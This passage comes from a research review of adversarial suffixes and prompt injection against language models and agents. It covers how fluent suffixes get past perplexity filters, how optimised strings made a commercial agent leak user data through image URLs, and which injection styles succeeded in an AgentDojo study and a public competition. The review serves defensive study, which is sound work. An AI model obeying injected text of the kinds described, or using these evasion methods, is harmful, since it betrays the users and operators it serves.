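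| All 100 tokens | 4.2 nats | 67 |
| 10 ordinary tokens and the gibberish | 7.0 nats | 1,100 |

A whole-input filter compares the perplexity of the entire message with a threshold. With a threshold of 1,000, it would block the short message and pass the long one, although both contain the same gibberish. A sliding-window filter measures the perplexity of a few tokens at a time and blocks the message if any window is above the threshold. A window inside the gibberish has a perplexity of about 8,100 no matter how much ordinary text surrounds it.

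Windows also pick up unusual text in legitimate messages. Code, surnames, order numbers and languages that the scoring model predicts poorly can have high perplexity. If a customer's street name takes up four tokens at 9 nats each, a ten-token window with six ordinary tokens around it has a perplexity of about 220. Whether that triggers an alarm depends on the threshold, and published thresholds differ widely. *ArtPrompt* (2024), on jailbreaks that draw words with keyboard characters, used 175.57 for whole requests. *Logit-Gap Steering* (Li and Liu, 2025) used 1,000.

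### Filters that caught GCG

Perplexity filters did well in the first tests. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any plain harmful request in AdvBench, then tested GCG suffixes on five open models. The windowed filter caught every attack, and the whole-input filter missed 1% on one model and none on the others.

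They also set the search to aim for low perplexity, as an attacker who knew about the filter would. It rarely found strings that had low perplexity and still worked as attacks. Once the strings looked ordinary, they worked no better than a request with no suffix. One variant did better, with 32% of its strings passing the windowed filter.

The whole-input filter also wrongly flagged an average of 6% of ordinary instructions, and the windowed filter flagged 9%. Jain and colleagues considered these rates too high for a filter that discards messages, and suggested using the filter to decide which messages need further checks. The survey *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), however, described false alarms as rare because legitimate messages are rarely improbable.

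Jain and colleagues warned that their results depended on how weak text searches were in 2023, and that those searches might improve quickly. Attackers can now lower a string's perplexity in several ways without losing its effect.

### Fluent strings that passed

Li and Liu searched for suffixes among text to which the model assigned high probability. They compared these with GCG suffixes and random characters on 13 open models, adding a short affirmative phrase to the end of each. A request counted as a success if any of eight suffixes worked. The filter scored the whole input, with a threshold of 1,000.

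| Suffix | Typical perplexity of the suffix | Success without filter | Success with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent, optimised | 23 | 76.9% | 76.0% |
| Random characters | 871 | 54.4% | 52.7% |
| GCG | 29,885 | 64.7% | 1.0% |

The filter almost eliminated GCG but barely affected the fluent suffixes. Scoring only the suffix might have caught more of them, as Li and Liu point out, but a median perplexity of 23 leaves little to detect. But the fluent suffixes barely transferred to Claude Haiku 4.5, where they succeeded 5.4% of the time, compared with 4.0% for an affirmative phrase alone.

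Attacks written by people are also fluent. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) collected 100 jailbreak prompts, such as role-plays and hypothetical scenarios, from more than 40 public sources. It tested them on six open models and scored them with a windowed perplexity detector at five thresholds. The detector flagged none of the 3,000 records, including 346 successful jailbreaks. The records include the same prompts at several thresholds, so there were far fewer than 346 distinct successful attacks.

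Filters are also unreliable against planted documents. In *Beyond Explicit Refusals*, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) planted fluent documents that made a question-answering system give vague answers. A planted document had a higher perplexity than a genuine one 55% of the time for general questions, which is close to guessing, and 76% of the time for questions that required several facts. For financial questions the rate was only 20%, so a filter that blocked high-perplexity text would have blocked mostly genuine documents.

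Other tests on planted text found that filters work until the attacker adapts to them. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, 2026), planted text had higher perplexity than clean text at first, but lower perplexity after the attacker adapted. *MemPoison* (2026) tested filters on entries that an agent saves to its long-term memory. Strict thresholds stopped some cruder attacks but couldn't stop the more natural-looking ones without making the agent noticeably less useful.

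### What fluent suffixes still leave behind

A suffix with low perplexity can still be distinguished from ordinary text. In *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026) collected 1,012 attacks from five search methods, including GCG. They compared these with 1,012 harmless prompts, chosen so that their perplexities had the same spread as those of attacks from the three methods designed to produce fluent text. This matching guaranteed that whole-input perplexity would be higher for an attack than for a harmless prompt about half the time, and the measured rate was 46% to 51%, depending on the model. The best windowed filter still ranked the attack higher 77% to 91% of the time, which means that many attacks contained a stretch that was stranger than the rest.

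Their own detector looks for a sustained change. At each token, it measures how uncertain the model is about what comes next. It then calculates how far that uncertainty lies above the typical level in the system instructions, giving a standardised value Zₜ, and keeps a running total that cannot fall below zero:

Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + Zₜ).

Suppose a rare surname adds 4 to the total and each ordinary token after it subtracts 0.5. The total returns to zero after eight ordinary tokens. A 20-token suffix that adds only 1 per token raises the total to 20 and sets off the alarm, although no single token is as unusual as the surname.

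On Llama-2-7B, this detector ranked the attack above the harmless prompt 88% of the time, compared with 77% for the best windowed filter. A version that added up surprise instead of uncertainty reached 92%, so the running total seems to matter more than the choice of signal. Many optimised suffixes are therefore slightly unusual throughout, even when their average perplexity looks normal. But 200 of the 1,012 attacks were ordinary GCG gibberish, which makes the task easier. Alshaalan and Rodrigues did not test text planted in documents, and they expect that attackers could try to keep the signal low.

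### Rewording and scrambling the input

Some defences change a message instead of judging it. Jain and colleagues had a chatbot paraphrase each harmful request, suffix included, before the target model saw it:

| Model | Success with no suffix | With a GCG suffix | With the suffix, after paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 5% | 79% | 5% |
| Guanaco-7B | 31% | 96% | 33% |
| Alpaca-7B | 95% | 96% | 88% |

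On Vicuna and Guanaco, paraphrasing removed almost all of the suffix's effect. In most cases the paraphraser reworded the request and left out the gibberish. Alpaca complied with nearly everything even without the suffix, so paraphrasing made little difference. The defence reduced the quality of answers to ordinary requests by roughly 10% to 15%. Jain and colleagues also showed that a paraphraser can be attacked. With access to its weights, they made one repeat an adversarial string exactly.

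Retokenisation is a milder change. It keeps the characters but splits some tokens into smaller pieces, so the model receives a different sequence. This cut GCG's success rate from 79% to 52% on Vicuna and from 95% to 52% on Guanaco, but did not reduce it on Falcon.

SmoothLLM, another published defence, makes several copies of a message, randomly changes some of the characters in each and follows the majority of the replies. It works against GCG because most GCG strings stop working after losing a single token. If a suffix has 100 characters and each has a 10% chance of changing, the chance that the whole suffix survives in one copy is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000, so few copies still contain a working attack. Pratap and colleagues cite published results in which this kind of noise cut GCG's success rate to below 1%.

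A role-play jailbreak can still work with a few misspellings because the model can still understand it. When Pratap and colleagues tested SmoothLLM on their fluent jailbreaks, the average attack success rate rose slightly, from 13.3% to 15.2%. A defence that rewords or summarises each message seven times and takes a vote did no better, at 16.0%. These attacks work through their meaning, which a good paraphrase preserves. The success rate was 13.2% whether the last 10%, 30% or 50% of a prompt was deleted before checking it, so the attacks had no removable suffix.

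Optimised strings sometimes still work after the input is altered. *GhostPrompt* (2026) tested suffixes on models that read images as well as text, and retokenisation reduced their success by less than 10%. Zhang and colleagues tested planted documents by paraphrasing the user's question, and success on general questions fell only from 96.7% to 91.3%. They left the attacker's text unchanged, so the test shows little about what rewording that text, for example a courier's note, would do.

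### Cause or by-product

Strangeness alone isn't enough to make an attack succeed more often. In Li and Liu's tests, the affirmative phrase by itself succeeded 35% of the time, averaged over the 13 models, compared with 33% when random characters came before it. The characters did change individual results, raising success from 59% to 68% on one small Llama model and lowering it from 24% to 12% on a Qwen model. This variation may be why eight different random strings together succeeded more often than one.

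The text doesn't have to be strange either, because fluent suffixes and handwritten role-plays both work. Li and Liu found that one of their fluent suffixes moved a model's internal state away from the refusal direction 2.5 times as far as a random suffix did. This fits the second view, and the success of fluent text also fits the third.

Some gibberish also contains meaningful fragments. Wang and Qi (2025), in *Augmented Adversarial Trigger Learning*, changed GCG's score to put more weight on words that set the format of the reply. The resulting suffixes consisted mainly of format words such as "step" and "section", though perplexity filters could catch them. Of 100 suffixes optimised on one request each, 30 worked on more than 80% of new requests to Llama-2, compared with 9 for GCG. A given suffix also tended to produce the same layout, such as numbered steps, whatever the request. These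 suffixes may have worked as garbled formatting instructions. The overlap in words doesn't prove this, because the search rewarded replies with that layout.

Some evidence suggests that strangeness helps an attack, even if it isn't essential. SmoothLLM's noise raised the success of fluent jailbreaks on Phi-4, a Microsoft model, from 24% to 38%. Pratap and colleagues suggest that the misspellings left the meaning intact but made the text less like the requests Phi-4 had learned to refuse. Retokenisation had a similar effect on Vicuna, raising its compliance with plain harmful requests from 6% to 11%. The first view predicts these results, since the request stayed the same and only its form became less familiar. But the evidence is weak, because the Phi-4 increase was one of 30 comparisons, with no correction for their number, and the same defences lowered success on some other models.

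The evidence therefore suggests that gibberish is mostly a by-product of the search, though it may have a small effect of its own on models whose refusals are already unreliable. A direct test would compare equally effective strings that differ in perplexity. Alshaalan and Rodrigues instead matched attacks with harmless text, which tests a detector, and Li and Liu compared suffixes that came from different searches and differed in strength.

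To test whether strangeness itself weakens refusal or is only a by-product, researchers could collect fluent and unreadable strings of the same length, put them in the same position and keep only those that raise the probability of a target reply by the same amount. They could then compare the strings on measures not used in the matching, such as success on new requests, movement along the refusal direction and the ability to override an operator's rule. If strangeness is a by-product, perplexity should predict none of these. If it weakens refusal, the unreadable strings should work on more new requests than the fluent ones, because text that safety training never covered would be unfamiliar next to any request.

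## Do the system instructions lose their influence, or are they outweighed?

Suppose a customer adds an adversarial string to a message, and the shop's agent pays a refund that its instructions forbid. The rule against the refund may have influenced the model as strongly as ever, but the string outweighed it. Or the string may have stopped the rule from affecting the reply at all. An attack success rate can't distinguish these cases, because the attack succeeds in both. Stronger wording should help if the rule is outweighed, but may do little if the rule no longer affects the reply.

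### Measuring influence in log-odds

To tell the cases apart, researchers can run the model with the instructions in its context and again without them. Call a reply compliant if it obeys the shop's rule, here by refusing the refund. If the model gives a compliant reply with probability p, the log-odds of that reply are ln(p / (1 − p)). Log-odds of 0 mean an even chance, and positive values mean that the model usually refuses. The influence of the instructions is the change they make:

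influence = log-odds with the instructions − log-odds without them.

This table uses invented numbers as an illustration, with the matching chance of a refusal in brackets:

| Situation | With instructions | Without instructions | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No string | +4 (98.2%) | +1 (73.1%) | 3 |
| The string outweighs the instructions | −2 (11.9%) | −5 (0.7%) | 3 |
| The instructions lose their influence | −2 (11.9%) | −2.2 (10.0%) | 0.2 |

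With the instructions in place, adding the string leaves the agent refusing 11.9% of the time, whether the string outweighs the instructions or removes their influence. If it outweighs them, it lowers the log-odds of refusal by 6 with or without the instructions. If it removes their influence, the string itself lowers the log-odds by only 3.2, and the other 2.8 of the drop comes from losing the instructions' effect. A real attack could partly outweigh the instructions and partly reduce their influence.

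Suppose the shop then finds wording for the rule that doubles its influence. If the string only outweighs the rule, the log-odds rise from −2 to +1 and the agent refuses 73% of the time. If the rule has lost its influence, doubling the remaining 0.2 raises the log-odds only to −1.8, and the agent refuses 14% of the time.

Subtracting probabilities would make it harder to tell whether the instructions had lost influence or been outweighed. In the outweighed case, the instructions raise the chance of a refusal by 11 percentage points, compared with 25 without the string, even though their effect on the log-odds is the same. Log-odds also suit the way a model chooses its words, because it scores every candidate token and then converts the scores into probabilities. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) points out that the gap between two tokens' scores equals the log-odds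 between them when only those two tokens are considered.

A refusal or a refund call is many tokens long, which makes the measurement harder. *A Mechanistic Analysis of In-Context Learning and Out-of-Context Hallucination* (2026) fixes a reply, changes the rule in the context and adds up the change in log-probability at each token of the reply. Without a fixed reply, a different rule could lead the model to write different words, which would affect everything after them. For the shop, a researcher could score one refusal and one refund call this way, though the model might also refuse using different words.

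A full test needs four contexts: one with only the instructions, one with only the string, one with both, and one with neither. Each available study covers part of this design.

### Instructions that the model can still recite

In 2024, Geiping and colleagues gave an early demonstration that optimised strings can defeat a written rule. They gave Llama-2-7B-Chat various system instructions and added an order never to reveal them. They then ran GCG over a collection of such instructions, using the text of each as the target reply. Because the target changed with the instructions, the search had to find a string that worked like a general command to copy.

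They tested the strings on instructions left out of the search. With one string, the replies overlapped with the hidden text by 90.4% on average. Another string, which made the model put its instructions into an email to the attacker using an email command described in those instructions, scored 54.7%. Strings without letters worked slightly better than those drawn from all keyboard characters, while strings made only of English words did worse.

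The model could repeat its instructions only because it still had access to them. In one published example, the copied text includes the order not to reveal it. The string therefore made the model disobey an order it could still read, rather than cutting off its access to the instructions.

Geiping and colleagues also tested a case much like the shop's. They told a car dealer's chatbot never to give a refund, whatever the complaint, and searched for a 64-token string to add to a customer's request. With the string added, the chatbot promised a full refund every time. It had no refund tool, so it could not issue the refunds.

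All the reported attacks in both experiments were run with the rule in place. Without the rule, the same string might have produced the refund more reliably, or no more often than it did with the rule. The experiments therefore can't show whether the string outweighed the rule or removed its influence.

### Where the attention goes

Most of the internal evidence concerns attention. Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Tracker*, studied handwritten injections, such as an order to ignore the previous instruction and print a particular word. For each attention head, they added up the weights that the last token of the prompt gave to the tokens of the original instruction:

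Attn(I) = Σ αᵢ, summed over the tokens i of the instruction I.

When the data contained an injection, certain attention heads in Llama-3-8B gave much less weight to the instruction and more to the injected command. Hung and colleagues call this the distraction effect. Types of attack with higher success rates drew more attention away from the instruction.

They used the effect to build a detector. They kept a head only if its average attention to the instruction in normal prompts, minus four standard deviations, was still higher than its average in attacked prompts plus four standard deviations. They needed only thirty generated sentences and one simple attack to find these heads. The detector averages Attn(I) over them and raises an alarm when the average is low. On five models with 1.5 to 9 billion weights, it improved a standard detection score by up to 10% over existing methods. The same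 heads also worked for other attacks and datasets.

Hung and colleagues infer from this that models follow the injected command because attention has moved away from the instruction. That is plausible, but they measured attention and outcomes without changing the instruction or the attention it received. Attention weights also sum to one, so any added text takes some share from the rest. The instruction's share would fall whether the instruction was outweighed or lost its influence.

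Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *IterInject*, went further by changing the model's attention. They analysed 90 agent cases on Qwen3.5-27B, a larger and newer model with 64 layers. Each case combined a user's ordinary task with a planted command, which succeeded in 28 cases, partly succeeded in 30 and failed in 32. The last token attended more to successful commands than to failed ones, mostly between layers 31 and 47.

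The researchers then blocked the last token's attention to the inserted text while the model generated its response. Blocking it in five layers of that range stopped 9 of the 28 successful attacks (32%). Blocking it in earlier layers stopped 4 (14%), and blocking it in later layers stopped 3 (11%). The gap between 9 and 4 could be chance, and the researchers had chosen the five layers because attention differed most there.

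They also adjusted attention by varying amounts in the same five layers. A head computes a score for each earlier token and turns the scores into weights, so adding b to a token's score multiplies its weight by eᵇ relative to the other tokens' weights.

| Added to the score of the inserted text | Relative weight multiplied by | Cases in which the outcome changed |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.37 | 1 of 28 successful attacks stopped |
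| −2 | 0.14 | 2 of 28 stopped |
| −5 | 0.007 | 6 of 28 stopped |
| −10 | 0.00005 | 10 of 28 stopped |
| +1 | 2.7 | 5 of 32 failed attacks succeeded |
| +2 | 7.4 | 7 of 32 succeeded |
| +5 | 148 | 8 of 32 succeeded |
| +10 | 22,000 | 15 of 32 succeeded |

This is good evidence that attention to the inserted text affects what an agent does. But 18 of the 28 attacks still worked when the weight was reduced almost to zero, presumably because the inserted text reached the response through other layers, or through later tokens that already carried its content.

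The experiment still doesn't show whether the instructions lost their influence or were outweighed, because the researchers changed attention only to the inserted text. In the invented example, removing the string's effect returns the log-odds of refusing to +4 in either case. Blocking attention to one part of the context also leaves more attention for the rest, including the instructions. A more informative experiment would block attention to the instructions while leaving the string in place. The log-odds should then fall from −2 towards −5 if the string outweighs the rule, but barely change if the rule has already lost its influence.

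### Attention is a poor measure of influence

Several results from 2026 show why falling attention to the system instructions doesn't prove that they have lost influence. Trained models often give a large attention weight to the first token in the context, even though it doesn't contribute much information. In *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, Xiang (2026) therefore considers attention weights an unreliable guide to how information moves through a model.

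A study of automated grading by Li, Filippov and colleagues (2026), *Important You should give me full credits!*, gives an example with competing instructions. Students' answers contained an order to award full marks, and the researchers added one of three defensive instructions to the grading prompt. They then measured attention in Qwen3-4B, averaged over all layers and heads:

| Defensive instruction | Position | Attention it received | Attention to the injected order |
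|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the student's text as data | Before the answer | 0.073 | 0.0095 |
| Check for adversarial content | After the answer | 0.071 | 0.0151 |
| Final limit on how to grade | After the answer | 0.090 | 0.0143 |

The final limit received the most attention, but the instruction to treat the answer as data reduced attention to the injected order more, by about 55% compared with 32%. The researchers suggest this is because the instruction came before the injected order and could shape how the model read it, whereas the other two came after the model had already processed the order. The shop's rules also come before the injected order, so they have the same advantage.

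This comparison is suggestive, but it covers only one small model. The researchers also used attention to measure how much the injected order was suppressed, so they didn't show which instruction changed the grade most. The attention an instruction receives may matter less than its effect on how the model processes the rest of the context.

*Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (Ou, 2026) reports a sharper split between attention and influence. Attention to the user's true request rose two- to threefold, yet removing that attention didn't change the output. This shows that a model can attend closely to a request that has no effect on its answer. However, the experiment interfered directly with the model's internal state, so it doesn't show that text alone can produce the same split.

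Attention to an instruction can still affect how well a model follows it. When Xiang increased small models' attention to their instructions, the models followed them better, but they predicted text slightly less well and began to echo the instructions. Unlike the experiment on agents, this one changed attention to the instructions themselves, but it involved no attacker.

### Comparing the model with and without instructions

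*The System Prompt Illusion* (Usama and Chang, 2026) reports the most direct comparison of models with and without system instructions. They ran 100 questions through each of 17 open models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights, first without system instructions and then with each of 20 short ones. At every layer, they compared the model's activations with and without the instructions using a similarity score that equals 1 for matching patterns, and counted the layer as changed if the score fell below 0.95.

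In the 14 smaller models, instructions to adopt a persona changed 50.3% of layers on average, and instructions about format changed 44.5%. Safety instructions changed only 7.3%, hardly more than the 4.9% for minimal instructions, which were meant to approximate having no instructions. The pattern was the same in the largest models. Telling a model that it had no restrictions affected almost the same layers as telling it to be safe. A simple classifier could still identify the category of instruction from any layer, so the layers contained information about the safety instructions even though those instructions changed the models' processing little.

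Usama and Chang suggest that this explains why safety instructions are easy to bypass. But their choice of questions could also explain the result. The 100 questions covered general knowledge, reasoning and writing, and a safety rule gives a model little reason to answer these differently. Similarly, the shop's ban on refunds shouldn't affect the answer when a customer only asks where a parcel is. A fairer test would use requests that the rule forbids.

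The similarity score is also insensitive to small changes, which can matter a great deal, since shifting activations along the refusal direction is enough to make a model refuse harmless requests. Across the 17 models, larger internal changes tended to come with larger changes in the wording of replies (rank correlation 0.76). But the study contained no adversarial strings, so it covers only the two contexts without an attack. It also measures the instructions' effect on internal activations rather than the odds of a compliant reply.

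### Over a long agent run

An agent's instructions stay in place while tool results and earlier replies pile up after them, so their influence may change without any attack. Xiang tested this by giving a model two different prompts followed by exactly the same text, then measuring the difference that remained in its activations. In trained models with up to 1.5 billion weights, the difference after t tokens shrank roughly in proportion to

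t^(−α), with α mostly between 0.55 and 0.7 beyond the first layers.

At that rate, ten times as much text leaves between a fifth and just over a quarter of the original difference. The difference faded about as fast for two unrelated sentences as for two that differed by one word. Xiang also cites Marklová and colleagues (2026), who used a method close to the influence measure. They scored the same generated text under different prompts and found that the prompt's effect on the model's predictions faded as context accumulated.

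Fixing the text in this way leaves out the influence that instructions have through the agent's own earlier replies. If the shop's agent refuses a refund early in a conversation, that refusal stays in the context and may make a later refusal more likely, even after the rule's direct effect has faded. Xiang found that a prompt's language remained recognisable from the text a model went on to write, although its trace in the activations faded.

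In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) tested behaviour over longer runs, with 4,416 trials on 12 models. Each agent investigated an invented server fault and had to follow eight formatting rules. Three rules required something, such as an incident number in every reply, and five prohibited something, such as bullet points. Mistral Large 3's compliance with the ban on bullet points fell from 73% at turn 5 to 33% at turn 16, but it included the incident number every time. Two of the other three models with detailed data showed a similar pattern, while Gemma 4 31B followed nearly all the rules throughout.

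Prohibitions and requirements could have weakened equally, despite the contrast in their compliance rates. Compliance with the ban on bullet points fell from 73% to 33%, a drop of 1.7 in log-odds. If compliance with a requirement started at log-odds of +8 and fell by the same amount, it would go from 99.97% to 99.8%, which would look like 100% in the 30 trials that Gamage ran for each condition. The trials also don't show whether the ban lost influence or the growing conversation strengthened the model's tendency to use bullet points.

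Gamage attributes the failures to attention spreading over more text, but didn't measure attention. In a control experiment, some trials added about 10,000 tokens of cloud-computing tool descriptions to the context, and others added slightly longer neutral descriptions. In the two models that received both, the content of the cloud descriptions accounted for 62% to 100% of the added failures, so length alone can't explain most of them. The rules came from a file that the agent read at turn 2, so the trials didn't test rules in the system message.

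Repeating the rules before the point where a model usually began to fail restored compliance. That would help the shop too, because an attacker has less to overcome once a rule has faded during a long conversation. In the invented example, suppose a string lowers the log-odds of refusal by 3. The agent would refuse the refund 73% of the time if the string arrived at the start of the conversation, when the rule's influence is 3, but only 27% of the time if the same string arrived after that influence had fallen to 1.

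## Do optimised strings threaten agents built on today's models?

Most of the strings described so far worked on small open chatbots and only had to change what the model wrote. Getting a refund from the shop's agent is harder because the customer's string has to make the model call the refund tool with the right order number, and the shop may use a closed model whose weights the customer doesn't have.

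### Commercial agents in 2024

Fu, Li and colleagues (2024) got past both obstacles in *Imprompter*. They searched for obfuscated strings that would make an agent leak its user's personal details. On Mistral's LeChat agent, one string made the model copy such details from the conversation into the web address of an image. The user's browser then requested the image, which sent the details to the attacker's server, while the user saw only an empty reply. The string triggered the image request correctly every time, and about 80% of what it extracted was personal information.

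The researchers had similar success with ChatGLM, another commercial agent, and with an agent they built on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. In their scenario, the victim finds the string on a prompt-sharing website, where someone has described it as a way to polish cover letters. Nobody could tell what the string really did without running it.

Fu and colleagues didn't have access to the products' own weights, but the companies had published versions of the underlying models, so the search ran on a model closely related to its target. The result is a serious warning for any agent built on an open model, but it doesn't show what happens when the attacker has no similar model to work with.

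### Gibberish against plain language

Hofer and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of optimised strings on newer agents. They used AgentDojo, a set of simulated environments in which an agent handles office work, banking, travel bookings or Slack messages. Each test pairs a user's task, such as summarising unread emails, with an attacker's task, such as sending calendar entries to an outside server. The attacker's text goes where a stranger could plausibly write, such as the body of an email.

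After the run, a program inspects the simulated environment to see whether the agent sent the email or moved the money. An agent that only announces a transfer doesn't count as compromised, and neither would the car dealer's chatbot that promised refunds without a refund tool. AgentDojo has over 900 pairs of user and attacker tasks. The researchers used 80 of them, combining five user tasks with four attacker tasks in each of the four environments.

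Each of their GCG strings contained a readable command, with 15 optimised gibberish tokens before it and 15 after it. They optimised the tokens to make the agent confirm that it would carry out the command, because this worked better than optimising for the tool call itself.

The competing method, Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), doesn't need access to the weights of the agent's model. A language model, here GPT-5, writes attacks in ordinary language and revises them based on the agent's responses. A second model scores the results so that the search can drop weak attempts. For both methods, the researchers ran four separate searches and tried each resulting attack six times.

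They also made universal versions, in which the same surrounding text had to work with different commands and user tasks. The table shows the results on Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion weights. The first two figures come from *Learning to Inject* (Chen, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026), which follows the same protocol.

| Planted text | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Plain command | 11.2% |
| Command surrounded by random tokens | 9.7% |
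| Command surrounded by GCG tokens, tailored to the task pair | 23.0% |
| Command surrounded by GCG tokens, universal | 24.1% |
| Plain-language attack from TAP, tailored to the task pair | 44.6% |
| Plain-language attack from TAP, universal | 45.2% |

Random tokens didn't raise the command's success rate, which agrees with the earlier evidence that strangeness alone has little effect. Optimising the tokens roughly doubled the rate, but plain language raised it to nearly twice that level.

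The placement of the tokens also mattered. In the office environment, the attack succeeded about 14% of the time with tokens on both sides of the command, about 8% with all 30 tokens before it, and about 3% with all 30 after it. The suffix was therefore the weakest arrangement here, although it was very effective on chatbots. This comparison covers only one environment and one model.

GCG's gradients added little. When Hofer and colleagues replaced them with random proposals in the Slack and office environments, the success rate rose from about 25% to about 33%. Ben-Tov and Sharif had seen much the same with jailbreaks. So had Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard (2026) in *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors*, where a basic random search succeeded on 42% of requests to Llama-2, and GCG on 45% with equal computation. An attacker therefore doesn't need gradients, but still needs the model's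 output probabilities, which many commercial services don't reveal in full.

Plain-language search was also faster. A tailored attack took about 0.6 hours with TAP and 1.5 hours with GCG on one high-end processor. A universal attack took 2.4 hours with TAP and 21.9 with GCG, which has to run every candidate on all 18 training pairs.

However, GPT-5 wrote TAP's attacks, and it is far more capable than the model they targeted. When the researchers used the smaller GPT-5-mini instead, the success rate of universal TAP fell from 45.2% to 10.7%, less than half of GCG's 24.1%. The tailored version fell only from 44.6% to 36.6%. Plain language therefore beat gibberish as a universal attack here because a strong model wrote it, not because plain language is inherently better.

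That dependence probably favours plain-language attacks in the long run, since attackers can use each new generation of models to write them. In *AutoDojo* (2026), attacks that a language model had refined succeeded 52.4% of the time on undefended agents, compared with 23.1% for the best earlier method given the same number of trials. The researchers expect the rate to rise as the models that write the attacks improve.

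### From one model to another

GCG can attack a closed model only by transfer, using strings optimised on another model. Hofer and colleagues tested strings optimised on Qwen3-4B on seven other models. They chose 20 task pairs for which the search had produced a working string, so the success rates on Qwen3-4B are higher in this test than in the full one.

| Model | Tailored strings | Universal strings |
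|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (used for the search) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 2% each | under 2% each |

Whether the strings worked on another model depended much more on its family than on its size. Qwen3-235B has nearly 60 times as many weights as the model used for the search, but the strings still worked on it about a quarter of the time. They almost never worked on GPT-5-mini, which is small by its developer's standards. The Qwen models presumably share training data and methods that the strings exploit. Some of the successes may also be due to the readable command, which could work without any optimised tokens.

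Gemini 2.5 Flash is a partial exception. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, it obeyed a plain command in only 0.5% of 949 task pairs, so the universal tokens probably contributed to the 7.7%. The two experiments used different selections of tasks, so the comparison is only rough.

Attacks written by people transfer unevenly as well. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. The organisers then tried a selection of the successful attacks on every model. Those that had worked on a large Qwen model succeeded 0% of the time on Claude Opus 4.5 and 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on the other models 44% to 81% of the time.

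Gibberish strings are therefore not the only attacks that fail to transfer from weaker models to stronger ones. An attack that works on a weak model may rely on a weakness that stronger models don't have. An attacker would do better to search for attacks on the most resistant model available, but the most resistant models in the competition were closed, and GCG can't run on closed models.

The experiment by Hofer and colleagues may also understate how well strings transfer, because they optimised each string on a single model. Nurlanov and colleagues optimised strings on several models at once. A gradient search needs those models to share a vocabulary, but a search without gradients can give every model the same text and let each split it into its own tokens. Adding a model with a different vocabulary raised the share of harmful requests for which strings transferred to GPT-4 Turbo from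 12.2% to 22.0%. However, the targets were old chatbots, and the researchers allowed up to 20 strings per request. None of these studies tested strings from this kind of search on a current closed model making tool calls.

### Why a low success rate can still matter

On GPT-5, the GCG strings that Hofer and colleagues had optimised on open models succeeded less than 1% of the time. The best plain-language attacks reached 4.7%. These rates would be reassuring if an attacker had only one chance. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in n attempts is

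1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, an attacker who makes 20 independent attempts has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of succeeding at least once. At 0.5% per attempt, 20 attempts give about a 10% chance, and the attacker would need nearly 140 to have an even chance.

Some tasks are much easier to attack than others, so real attempts aren't independent. Hofer and colleagues ran 24 trials of the universal plain-language attack on each task pair with GPT-5 (four searches with six trials each), and 4.7% of trials succeeded. If attempts were independent and all pairs equally vulnerable, about 69% of pairs would have been compromised at least once, but only 30% were. About one in six trials succeeded on those pairs, and none succeeded on the rest.

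Tailored attacks were even more concentrated. Their average success rate was nearly the same, 4.5%, but they compromised only about 14% of the pairs, so they succeeded in roughly one trial in three on those. The shop can therefore learn little about its own risk from an average success rate. Twenty attempts will probably be enough if refunds happen to be a weak spot, but hundreds may fail otherwise.

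Results for Claude Opus 4.6 also suggest that risk depends heavily on the setting. According to VentureBeat, a prompt injection succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt when the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards. The chance of at least one success reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt, or 57.1% with safeguards. If attempts at the 17.8% rate had been independent, one would almost certainly have succeeded within 30 tries. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed.

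In the competition, the number of successful attacks on each model grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate, at 0.5%, but participants still attacked it successfully at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios. Unlike a courier writing a delivery note, they could see the conversation in advance and knew exactly which tool call to aim for. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

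The shop's customer can keep trying, perhaps from another account. The courier gets one chance per note but can put the same text in a thousand notes, which would lead to about five unauthorised refunds at a success rate of 0.5%.

### Mainly a laboratory tool?

The argument against worrying much about gibberish strings is that plain language usually serves an attacker better. In the main comparison, it worked about twice as often, took less computing time and required no access to the model's weights. It also gets past the perplexity filters that catch ordinary GCG strings, and a person glancing at the text is less likely to notice anything odd.

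The competition partly supports this view. Participants competed for a share of $40,000, and the strategies with the highest success rates all used readable text. Fake reasoning, written to look like the model's own, succeeded most often, at 4.3%, followed by instructions to suppress doubts and by promises and threats. But the competition wasn't a good test of optimised strings, because participants worked through a website that hid the models' names. They couldn't tell which models had public weights that could be used to search for such strings.

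The attacks that work may also be changing as models get stronger. Hofer and colleagues found that commands disguised as an urgent message from an administrator often fooled Qwen3-4B, while GPT-5 usually ignored them. The attacks that worked on GPT-5 looked like material the task called for. One was a bill containing the attacker's account details, which the agent read while helping the user pay. If the remaining weakness of strong models is text that looks legitimate, gibberish is poorly suited to exploiting it.

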